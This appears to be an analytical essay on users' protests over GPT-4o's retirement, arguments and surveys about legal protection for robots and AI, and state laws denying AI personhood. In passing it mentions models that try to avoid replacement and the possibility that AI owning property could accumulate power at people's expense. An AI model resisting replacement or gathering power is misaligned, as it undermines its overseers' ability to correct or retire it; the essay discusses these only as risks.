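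In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% of the posts showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% showed practical dependence on it, and 6% showed both. One user relied on the model as a partner in a creative business. Another named their chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

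Lai then compared posts that complained about losing a choice with those that didn't:

| Language in the post | Posts about lost choice | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Rights, consent or fair treatment | 27.7% | 14.9% |
| Grief, attachment or betrayal | 19.3% | 13.4% |

Lai found a statistically significant difference in rights language but not in grief language, and concludes that losing a choice turned complaints into demands about rights rather than making people express more grief. The evidence doesn't quite support that contrast. Rights language was 1.85 times as common in posts about lost choice, and grief language 1.44 times. Judging from the percentages, only about 83 posts mentioned lost choice, which is too few to tell whether those two ratios differ. The measures of lost choice and rights language also overlap, since Lai counted talk of choice and consent as rights language.

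The 381 accounts may also not reflect the views of ChatGPT's users as a whole. They averaged about four posts each, so a few prolific people could have shaped the percentages. People writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. The posts cover only nine days on one platform, and 59% matched none of Lai's ten categories.

Users can also grieve for a model and object to losing the choice to use it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese user who wrote that they had cried all morning, then asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

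Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts by what they asked for. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, the following shares asked for each thing (some asked for several):

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanations and accountability from the company | 46% |
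| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering how the model behaves | 21% |
| More control over which model to use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising users | 13% |
| Rights, welfare or moral status, for people or AI | 12% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model or release it for independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

Of these posts, 12% explicitly asked for rights or welfare, but that category includes users' rights as well as the model's, so the share asking on the model's behalf must be lower. Some people who wanted GPT-4o restored may have wanted it for the model's sake, but most demands concerned how OpenAI treated its customers. The shares are approximate. Wu has so far published only a preliminary check of how the posts were sorted, which covers 200 posts and looks at users' reasons, not their demands.

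On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. More than 20,000 people had signed a petition to keep the model, and Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. The protest was louder than in August, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

OpenAI pointed out that only 0.1% of daily users still used GPT-4o. That figure understates how many people preferred it, because only paying customers could choose it and they had to select it in place of the default. Even 0.1% is also a lot of people, 100,000 for every 100 million daily users. Still, the figure gave OpenAI an argument it didn't have in August, when GPT-4o had only just stopped being the default model.

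This time users also had two weeks' notice, after six more months with the model. OpenAI had come to treat the attachment as a problem, and described a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5. A member of its technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If a company accepts that argument, users' posts about how much they love a model become another reason to retire it.

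*Empathy Is Not What Changed* is too narrow when it interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, but 31% mentioned the style or quality of its answers and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A writer who has spent a year learning to work with one model loses something when the company withdraws it, whether or not they think of it as a friend.

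### What companies promised afterwards

In November 2025, between OpenAI's two removals, its competitor Anthropic published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the safety risk from models that try to avoid replacement, and the possibility that models have welfare.

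Anthropic didn't promise to act on a model's preferences or to keep old models available to the public. Keeping the weights lets it bring a retired model back later, but users who miss the model can't use it in the meantime. If Anthropic's users want what GPT-4o's users wanted, the promise to keep the weights will satisfy few of them. GPT-4o's users asked for access in 42% of the posts with a demand, and for preservation or independent use in only 4%.

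A promise that lasts as long as the company does also ends if the company fails, as the makers of Jibo and Moxie did. Keeping a model's weights doesn't preserve users' past conversations, which can matter to them too. In one of the cases Do and colleagues compared, the companion app Chai limited visible chat history to 14 days, and users objected that they needed older conversations to pick up where they had left off.

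### What the laboratory missed

Most of the laboratory research concerns robots, but the largest protest in these cases was about a chatbot. That is less surprising given that many people think there is some chance that ChatGPT has a mind, even though it has no body. The larger protest doesn't show that a body makes no difference to attachment, because far more people used ChatGPT than owned a Jibo or a Moxie. If one in ten of 20,000 robot owners protested, and one in 10,000 of 500 million chatbot users did, the chatbot protest would be 25 times larger, even though chatbot users were 1,000 times less likely to join. To compare the strength of attachment, researchers would need to survey a random sample of each machine's users before a withdrawal.

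The experiments also provided little evidence about how people react to losing a choice. When Nao pleaded to stay on, participants decided what happened to it, so they had no reason to complain about their own rights. GPT-4o's users had no such control, and many objected to that as well as to losing the model. They also blamed someone, though they hadn't seen anyone harm the model. "This feels cruel, Sam," one wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

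An experiment could separate the effect of pity from the effect of losing a choice. Researchers could have people use a chatbot for a month, then replace it immediately for one group and give another group the option to keep it. If complaints mostly disappeared in the group with the option, even among people who accepted the replacement, then lost choice would explain much of the anger. In a related experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues describe, people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, and the warning helped strongly attached people most.

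Laboratory averages are also a poor guide to whether a protest will succeed. The outcomes depended heavily on the company's situation:

| Withdrawal | Was the company or service closing? | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| AIBO repairs, 2014 | No | Repairs from another business |
| Replika's role-play, 2023 | No | Restored for existing users after seven weeks |
| Soulmate, 2023 | Yes | A week's notice |
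| Jibo, 2019 | Yes | A farewell message |
| Moxie, 2024 | Yes | Software that needed technical skill |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | No | Restored for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | No | Two weeks' notice |

Users got a company to reverse its decision only when it still had customers to keep and could switch the old version back on. Even then, the reversal was only partial. Replika didn't restore role-play for new users, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o for only about six more months. These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often protests work.

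These cases show that a committed minority can matter more than the average user, at least for a while. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and most people who heard Nao's plea switched it off anyway. A small group can win when giving way is easy for the company, but it has less leverage once the company has decided that keeping the machine is costly or unsafe. OpenAI could have met the most common demands from GPT-4o's users, for an explanation and continued access, without any new law.

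## The case for protecting robots by law, and what the public thinks of it

A company can bring back a chatbot when customers complain, but it can't do much about a stranger who torments a robot. The best-known argument for a law against this comes from Kate Darling, who also timed how long people hesitate before hitting a toy robot. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, asks whether societies should ban cruelty to some robots much as they ban cruelty to animals. Darling wrote the paper for a 2012 conference on robots and published it as a book chapter in 2016. The argument has four steps:

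1. People bond with social robots, even when they know exactly how the robots work.
2. Societies protect some animals partly because people feel for them, and pay less attention to what the animals themselves can feel.
3. People who are cruel to lifelike things may become crueller to living ones, and children may copy what they see.
4. A limited law modelled on animal-cruelty law could therefore be justified, even if robots feel nothing.

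There is plenty of evidence that people bond with robots, even robots that nobody designed to be liked. Darling describes a US military test of a six-legged robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel in charge couldn't bear to watch the robot drag itself along on its last leg, called the test inhumane and stopped it.

But people can care about one robot without wanting a law to protect all robots. Someone who loved their Jibo wanted its servers to stay on, but may not have minded what happened to a stranger's robot. Darling relies on the comparison with animals to argue that such affection could lead to legislation.

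### Whether animal law follows affection

Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, though no biological difference between the two animals justifies this. Darling thinks American restrictions on horse slaughter exist because the practice offends people. She also notes that few people supported early campaigns to save whales, and that support rose sharply after the public heard recordings of whale songs.

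Affection clearly matters, but it doesn't explain how the law treats farmed animals. The US Animal Welfare Act covers a pig in a research laboratory but exempts an equally lovable pig raised for food. The difference is that protecting the farmed pig would cost a large industry money. Cost may also help explain why governments agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, since few countries still had much of a whaling industry by then.

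Some animals have gained legal protection even though people feel little affection for them. In 2022 the UK included octopuses, crabs and lobsters in a new animal welfare law, after a review of about 300 scientific studies found strong evidence that they are sentient. The law mainly makes the government answer for how its policies affect these animals, and it does not ban boiling them alive.

If animal law is a guide, robots that people like could get protection where it costs little, such as a ban on kicking delivery robots. A law against wiping or retiring them would be expensive for companies and much harder to win. Robots also lack the kind of scientific evidence that helped crabs gain legal protection.

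Darling's comparison describes how laws come about but doesn't show that those laws are fair. If people protect horses and neglect cows for no good reason, perhaps they should treat cows better before protecting robots too. Darling recognises that many people will want to protect only things that can suffer, and so adds an argument about how cruelty affects the people who commit it or see it.

### Kant's argument about animals

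That argument comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that people have direct moral duties only to beings capable of rational choice. In his view this excludes animals, so a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not wrong the dog. Kant still condemned the man, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery sets out an argument for protecting robots that is adapted from one about animals. The original argument is that people who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat humans badly, and people ought to avoid doing things that have this effect, so they ought to avoid treating animals badly. The robot version replaces "animals" with robots that look and act like humans or animals. Flattery names Darling and 18 other scholars or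 teams who have defended it to some extent.

A law based on this reasoning would protect robots indirectly, for the sake of people. Laws against vandalising graves can work similarly, since someone can support them without believing that the dead care what happens to their graves.

Kant's argument against cruelty to animals applies to robots only if the look and sound of suffering are enough to harden people. Kant accepted that animals can suffer, so someone who beats a dog has to ignore real pain, while someone who beats a robot usually believes there is no pain to ignore.

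The possible reasons for a law also call for different laws:

| Reason | What the law would have to ban |
|---|---|
| Seeing a robot abused upsets people | Abuse in public, and perhaps videos of it |
| Children may copy what they see | Abuse in front of children |
| Abusing a robot hardens the abuser | Abuse in private as well |

A ban that reached into people's homes would intrude the most, so it needs the best evidence.

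### Whether cruelty to robots spreads to people

There is almost no direct evidence that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat others. Darling cites laws in many US states that recognise a link between animal abuse and child abuse. Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, replies that this link doesn't show that one causes the other, because an aggressive person may do both.

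Hurting animals and hurting people can be strongly linked even if neither leads to the other, in which case preventing cruelty to animals wouldn't protect people. Suppose that 5% of people are aggressive, and that each of them has a 40% chance of hurting animals and a separate 40% chance of hurting people. For everyone else, both chances are 2%. People who hurt animals will then be nearly seven times as likely to hurt people as those who don't (about 21% compared with 3%).

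The evidence is weaker still for robots. Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, which suggests that children don't carry conversational habits practised with artificial agents into conversations with people. That is one study, and it concerns talking rather than violence. Better evidence may come from the Sentience Institute, an American research group whose current projects include research on spillover effects from interactions with robots in Japan (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

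Yaniv Regev thinks people should change how they talk to chatbots. *Does Claude Feel The Whip?* (Regev, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, describes BadClaude, a tool that lets users crack an animated whip across the window of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Each crack interrupts the model and orders it to hurry up. Somebody later released GoodClaude, which praises the model instead. Regev worries that people who use the whip will carry the behavior into the rest of their lives, because "humans are notoriously bad at compartmentalizing behaviors". Children who learn to swear at school, for instance, end up swearing in front of their parents.

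People once made the same prediction about violent video games, and Regev accepts that decades of research never supported it. But Regev argues that players have no relationship with the characters they shoot, while many people confide in chatbots and ask them for advice. That might make a difference, but nobody has tested it. A relationship could just as easily make people kinder to the machine, in which case few would practise cruelty at all. The whip also seems closer to a video game than to the abuse of a confidant, since people shared it largely because they found it funny.

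Regev also mentions that the FBI began tracking animal cruelty in 2016 as a precursor to violence against people. Sweeney criticises this kind of correlation between the two.

The worry is most plausible for small children. Darling reports that they are regularly confused about whether social robots feel pain, and a child who can't tell the difference might treat a cat like a robot. Parents can usually step in at home without a law. Darling replies that a law would also set an example outside the home, and could spare a child from watching older children "torture" a robot on the playground.

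Weak evidence may be enough to justify being polite to a chatbot, because saying "please" takes almost no effort. A criminal law protecting robots needs much stronger evidence, because the state would be punishing people for damaging their own property.

### Cruelty as a vice

An argument from virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, doesn't depend on the missing evidence. On this view, someone who enjoys making a robot scream is showing a vice even if they never hurt a person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Virtue and Vice in Our Relationships with Robots* (2021) that although cruelty to a robot can reveal a bad character, kindness to one does little to show a good character.

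Many viewers of the robot abuse videos also judged the attackers by their character.

Virtue ethics is a poor basis for a law, though, because people with different characters can do the same thing. Most of the participants in *Punishable AI* broke a robot's legs because a researcher had asked them to, and several felt bad about it. An engineer who shoves a robot to test its balance isn't being cruel. A court would have to decide whether the defendant had enjoyed the act. Most legal systems also leave people free to be unpleasant as long as they don't harm anyone else.

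### Robots as tools and as fictional characters

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should build robots as tools and treat them as tools, rather than adapt their laws to lifelike robots. People own robots and choose their goals, so they also decide whether to build robots with needs that anyone must respect. Bryson also argued that treating machines as companions can take time and care away from people, and let manufacturers avoid blame for what their machines do.

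Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes a similar position on AI models in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He states that AIs have no feelings, and warns that a system trained to think it might have rights could be impossible to control. This is an objection to protecting machines for their own sake, so it has less force against Darling, who accepts that today's robots feel nothing.

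Flattery defends the Kantian argument but reaches a conclusion close to Bryson's. If abusing lifelike robots makes people worse, that is a reason to build fewer of them, since a child can't learn to ignore screaming from a toy that never screams. Rules on design would also be easier to enforce than rules on how people treat robots, because a regulator can inspect a few manufacturers but can't watch millions of homes. Design rules wouldn't fully solve the problem, since the colonel pitied a machine that nobody had designed to seem sociable.

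Sweeney agrees that people feel real empathy for robots but compares it to what they feel for characters in a film. On this account, a social robot is a mechanical object overlaid with a fictional character that its users create in their minds. Nobody can harm either the object, which has no feelings, or the character. People cry in the cinema and laugh about it minutes later, and they don't ask for laws to protect the characters. They also wouldn't want a law against decapitating teddy bears, even if they find it distasteful.

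The comparison with films works well for a short video of a stranger's robot, but less well for a machine someone has lived with, because few films affect people for so long. Most of the families who had bought a Luka still kept it after four years, and some users of GPT-4o grieved for it over several months.

Still, Sweeney's conclusion doesn't depend on how long the feelings last. A widow may treasure her husband's watch for decades. Her attachment gives other people a reason to be careful with the watch, but it doesn't give the watch any rights. Sweeney also warns that laws to protect robots could hinder the use of robots in social care, for example as companions for people with dementia.

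### What property law already covers

Many viewers of the robot abuse videos thought property law was enough, and for most of the well-known attacks they were right. Whoever tore the head off HitchBOT destroyed someone else's property. If people kick a company's delivery robots, the company can already ask the police to act or sue for the damage.

Property law leaves two main gaps in protecting robots. Courts usually base compensation on an item's replacement cost or market value, so an owner may get little for a ten-year-old AIBO robot dog that they loved. More importantly, owners can generally do what they like with their own robots. Darling points out that animal law, by contrast, prohibits people from mistreating even their own dogs and chickens. A law against robot cruelty would therefore mainly restrict how owners treat their robots.

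A law protecting robots would be hard to write. Darling suggests defining a social robot as a physical object that acts with some autonomy and is designed to interact socially with people. Darling notes that this definition would exclude the landmine robot. It would also exclude every chatbot, including GPT-4o, the subject of the largest protest on a machine's behalf. Lawmakers would also have to define mistreatment and make exceptions for repairs, recycling and safety tests. They would need an exception for research too, because without one the law might have banned several of the experiments that people now cite in its favour.

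Darling also warns that legal protection could discourage companies from investing in social robots, because it would limit what people can do with their property. A narrower law could penalize anyone who tortures a lifelike robot in public, even if they own it. That would address onlookers' distress with less risk to investment, though existing public disorder laws might already cover the worst cases.

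### Which protections people support

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people online about 11 rights that future robots and AIs might have. The participants opposed most of them but supported a right against cruel treatment. This right is the closest any of these surveys comes to Darling's proposal, and the support for it suggests that a cruelty law would be much more popular than legal personhood. People became more favourable to granting rights after reading that some other non-human entities already have them, or after reading corrections of common myths about the idea.

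De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) found a similar split in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, a survey of 439 people. Participants were more willing to give robots access to energy and updates than the right to vote or own property. But an owner who thinks of a robot as an appliance also wants it charged and updated, so support for these "rights" may have little to do with moral consideration.

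Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 US adults to assume that AI could feel pleasure and pain. Only about a third would give such an AI legal personhood, or the standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. That was the lowest share for any of the survey's nine groups, which included animals, the environment and corporations. Since corporations feel nothing, people evidently don't grant legal status according to who can suffer. Seeing a mind in a machine may therefore improve its legal position less than the laboratory experiments suggest.

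People also expect more of sentient machines than they would give them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI systems with subjective experience, using a scale on which 0 was neutral. Members of the public leaned slightly towards giving such systems legal protection (0.31) and slightly against giving them civil rights (−0.35). They agreed much more strongly that the systems should be held accountable (1.22) and should treat others well (1.43). Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 for legal protection.

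### Five years of the AIMS survey

The longest series of results comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. The newest figures, in the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), come from 1,344 people who answered in November 2026. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, gives some further results from the same survey:

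| Share of people who agreed | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They support a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AIs | 58% | 69% |
| They support legal rights for sentient robots or AIs | 37% | 31% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| They support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AIs would be harmful to people | 69% | 82% |

In 2026, 85% also wanted AI to be subservient to humans.

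These changes are larger than each survey's margin of error of about three points. The Sentience Institute aims to expand the range of beings that people care about, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fall in concern for AI.

Support for rights was 38% in 2023, so all of the fall came later. Support for a ban has risen fairly steadily. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the main survey found 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The often-quoted figure of 69% for 2023, which would mean that support hasn't changed since then, appears to come from a supplementary survey.

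The percentages probably overstate how many people hold firm views. They exclude everyone who chose "No opinion". If 15% of people did so on the ban question, for example, 69% agreement would amount to 59% of all adults. The percentages also include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would inflate support for both rights and a ban. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected about 15% to support rights in 2021 and 24% to support a ban, according to the Sentience Institute. Both results were more than double the forecasts.

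Survey results also depend on how researchers recruit people. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, the panel that supplied viewers for the robot abuse videos. In this group 57% supported the ban, nine percentage points fewer than in the representative sample, and they also showed less moral concern for AI. Experiments that use Prolific may therefore underestimate both the public's fear of machines and its sympathy for them.

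### Wanting a ban and protection at the same time

In the 2026 figures, 31% supported rights for sentient AI and 69% supported a ban on creating it. These add up to 100%, so the two groups could in principle be entirely different people, and the public's support for both needn't be contradictory.

Some people must hold a milder version of both views, however. If 64% think sentient AIs deserve respect and 69% want to ban them, at least 33% must agree with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 20% want both a ban and welfare standards. (People who chose "No opinion" make these minimums approximate.)

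People can consistently support both a ban on sentient machines and legal protection for them, because a ban is about whether to create such a machine and protection is about how to treat one that already exists. Someone can oppose breeding dogs with painful deformities and still want the law to protect the dogs already born with them. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) recommends against intentionally building conscious AI, partly because it might suffer, and also discusses provisional legal protections for it.

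Other people support a ban to protect humans. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that legal personhood for AI would be disastrous, and they recommend keeping AI non-conscious. Both groups could support a ban and still disagree about every other rule. Perceived harm rose from 69% to 82% while sympathy fell, which suggests that fear explains more of the growing support than sympathy does. The ban question is also specifically about sentience. For AI development in general, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow it down but not stop it.

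### Why these answers don't measure demand for a law now

Most of these questions ask what should happen if AI is sentient, and only about 17% of Americans think that some current AIs are. Even if all of those people wanted legal rights for AI today, that would be 17% of the public, about half of the 31% who support rights in the survey. If they support rights at the same rate as everyone else, about 5% of the public would want those rights today.

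True support could be higher than the survey implies, because many people are undecided. In 2024, 38% weren't sure whether sentient AI already existed, and some of them might want a law as a precaution. Support could also be lower if people picture something like a lovable film robot when they answer, but would be less willing to protect a customer-service chatbot. Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, thinks people already respond to the idea of including sentient AIs "as if they were already here". If so, some of the fall in support reflects annoyance with today's products.

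A survey answer also doesn't show how much someone cares about the issue. Only 4% of the representative sample in 2024 had seen anyone abuse a robot in person, and 13% had seen it in a GIF or other visual media. Few people are likely to base their vote on a problem they have never come across.

Darling's proposal doesn't depend on sentience, so a question about sentient AI can't measure support for it. A better question would be whether it should be illegal for someone to torture a lifelike robot in public, even if they own it and it feels nothing. Researchers could then ask supporters what penalty they would accept, and whether they would still want the law if it made home robots 10% more expensive.

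## What lawmakers and AI companies have done

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that no court or government has recognised a robot or an AI as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had made Sophia, a humanoid robot, a citizen, but it never released documents to support this. If sympathy for machines led to legal protection, some government should have given a machine its own legal status by now.

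Lawmakers have adopted other rules about machines, some of them as the protests over chatbots grew. That timing doesn't show that the protests caused those rules. The reasons sponsors gave are better evidence of why the rules were adopted, although politicians don't always give their real reasons.

### Electronic persons

The best-known proposal to give robots a legal status is in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution that listed six options for the European Commission to study. The last was to make the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The others included compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund.

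The proposal was about liability. Suppose a delivery robot learns by itself to cut across a cycle lane and injures someone. The manufacturer can argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, and the owner can argue that nobody told it to go there. Members worried that the victim would then have nobody to sue. They also stated that, for now, a human and not a robot must be responsible. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) reports that Mady Delvaux, who led the work, said the aim was to start a discussion about liability.

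The resolution describes emotional attachment to robots as a risk to people. Members wanted special attention paid to the emotional bonds that children, older people and people with disabilities might form with robots. An annex recommends that designers fit kill switches and make sure people can tell that a robot is a robot.

More than 150 experts opposed electronic personhood in an open letter, calling it "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Euronews (2018) reported. By June 2018 the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author was one of them. The signatories rejected the claim that humans cannot be held liable for what autonomous robots do, and thought Parliament's idea of robots came from science fiction. They also argued that a legal status modelled on that of humans would give robots rights that conflict with human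 rights law.

The argument about rights is weaker, because Parliament had proposed a duty to pay compensation, and companies have such duties without having the right to vote. The argument about liability is harder to answer. A robot has no money, so somebody would have to fund its electronic person before it could compensate anyone, and compulsory insurance can provide that compensation without creating a new kind of person. Parliament later adopted this view, stating in a 2020 resolution on liability for AI that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

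### American laws that deny personhood

Some American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood. By September 2026, legislators had introduced bills to do this in 12 states and enacted four of them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The table shows the four laws and two of the bills.

| State | Status | Main effect | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
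| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, animals, nature and objects | Protecting farming and the use of natural resources |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's code | Fear of digital systems replacing human government |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Stops courts and other public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Opposition to rights for nature and animals |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | Excludes AI and machines from the word "person" | Attachment to chatbots, human dignity, religion |
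| Oklahoma | Passed by the House, March 2026 | Would bar personhood for AI | People trying to marry AI companions, confusion about sentience |
| Ohio | In a House committee, April 2026 | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar it from marriage, property and company office | Liability, human control, religion |

Some of these laws are stricter than others. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislature removed the ban from its bill and passed a definition instead, though AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans. A definition settles what "person" means in existing statutes, so legislators can still give AI a particular right later. Utah's law is stricter, but the legislature can repeal it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that every such law closes the question permanently.

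The early laws had little to do with AI. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, told colleagues that the agriculture industry had raised the issue because it feared that farm animals might gain legal personhood. Nobody in Idaho was campaigning for nonhuman personhood, and Nichols called the bill "proactive". Senator James Patrick, a supporter, said of machines, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count," and evidently saw no conflict between being fond of a machine and denying it legal status.

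Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's personhood ban, objected to environmentalists using personhood as a legal weapon. Campaigners wanted personhood for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and in one poll 60% of Utahns at least somewhat supported protecting the lake through rights for nature. The House still passed the ban by 58 votes to 11 and the Senate by 19 to 6. Majority support for protecting a local lake didn't stop the bill, so sympathy for robots is unlikely to stop similar bills.

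Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces North Dakota's law to a different fear, that digital systems would replace human government.

Lawmakers behind newer bills have used people's attachment to machines as a reason to deny machines legal status. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) quotes sponsors who cited people with intense attachments to chatbots, including some who died by suicide. The sponsors also wanted to separate AI from "God-created life". According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills, the measure received a vote of 93 to 2 and became law in April 2026.

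Oklahoma Representative Cody Maynard mentioned people trying to marry AI companions and said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Oklahoma House passed the bill to deny AI personhood by 94 votes to 2.

These sponsors accept the laboratory findings that people see minds in machines and become attached to them, but they treat this as a mistake that the law should correct.

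A law on personhood probably can't correct it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay summarising a report on these bills, argues that a child won't become less attached to ChatGPT just because nobody can sue it. That seems right, since Tennessee's law requires no change to any chatbot.

### Ohio's bill and the case for a ban

A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm it causes, and make developers liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to rule out "the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He has also told Fox News that the law must keep humans in control as AI acts more like people, and has cited the religious doctrine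 that only humans are made in the image of God.

The bill's liability rules may disappoint some victims because they ensure that a person or company is responsible, but not that the responsible party has the money to pay. To recover money from a parent company, a victim would have to show, for instance, that the parent had deliberately left an AI subsidiary short of funds.

There is a reasonable case for denying AI personhood. A company could blame its own decisions on an AI that was legally separate from it. An AI system that could own property might accumulate wealth and power at people's expense. If AI systems could vote, a company could copy one a million times.

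AI Frontiers acknowledges these risks but favours narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting. It cites the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI own property and make contracts could help the law hold it accountable. An AI agent that needs money to pursue its goals might avoid breaking the law if a court could fine it. Fines could work even if the agent feels nothing, as they do with companies. Nobody has shown that AI agents would respond this way, so the argument supports keeping the option of legal personhood open more than it supports granting it now.

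Declaring AI nonsentient is harder to defend than denying it personhood, because legislators have authority over legal rights such as owning property, but a vote can't determine whether something feels pain. Ohio's declaration would apply "for all purposes" under state law, so a court might have to disregard new scientific evidence until legislators changed the statute.

The public may be more divided than the lopsided votes suggest. About three in ten Americans support rights for sentient AI, but only 2 of the 96 Oklahoma representatives who voted opposed the ban. Some of those supporters may see no need for rights today, and the rest have apparently put little pressure on legislators. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found almost no organised opposition, and many bills share nearly the same text. Missouri has one close to Ohio's, described in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*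 summary.

Ohio's bill was still in its House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. It will lapse unless it passes before the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Other lawmakers have tried to change what the machines do. Their main reason is user safety. California State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, cited teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. That law and New York's both require companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. All the rules below also require companies to tell at least some users that they are dealing with a machine:

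| Rule | In effect since | When companies must tell users |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | At the start, and every three hours in a long conversation |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | If a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, also every three hours |
| China's rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | At first use and on logging back in (2025 draft) |
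| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft that went beyond disclosure. It would have required companies offering emotional companionship to stop the conversation promptly when a user asked to leave, and barred them from obstructing the user's exit. Such a rule would cover both the needy replies and the curiosity hooks that companion apps use when people say goodbye. The regulator's stated concerns included addiction and emotional dependence, so this rule also protects users rather than machines.

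An early version of California's SB 243 would also have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill but kept the reminders.

More states are considering reminders. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that resemble a law passed in Oregon. All but one of the bills exempt chatbots built into another service. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, worries that legislators will think they have solved the problem while minors remain unprotected.

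### Whether telling people it's a machine helps

Disclosure works best when people might otherwise mistake an AI for a person. Someone who thinks a customer service chatbot is human may trust its promises or worry about wasting its time, and a one-sentence disclosure can correct the mistake.

People who become attached to a machine usually make no such mistake. Those who mourned their Soulmate companions knew they had been talking to software. The people who left Nao switched on and the volunteers who followed a robot through smoke could all see that they were dealing with a robot. Participants in these experiments effectively had full disclosure, and they still reacted socially, as the media equation predicts.

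Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, make a similar argument using the legal idea of informed consent. They doubt that people can learn enough about a social robot's influence to make a real choice, or that people who do know enough can act on it. Like Sweeney, they compare attachment to robots with attachment to film characters. Their argument is legal and ethical, and they don't test any warning.

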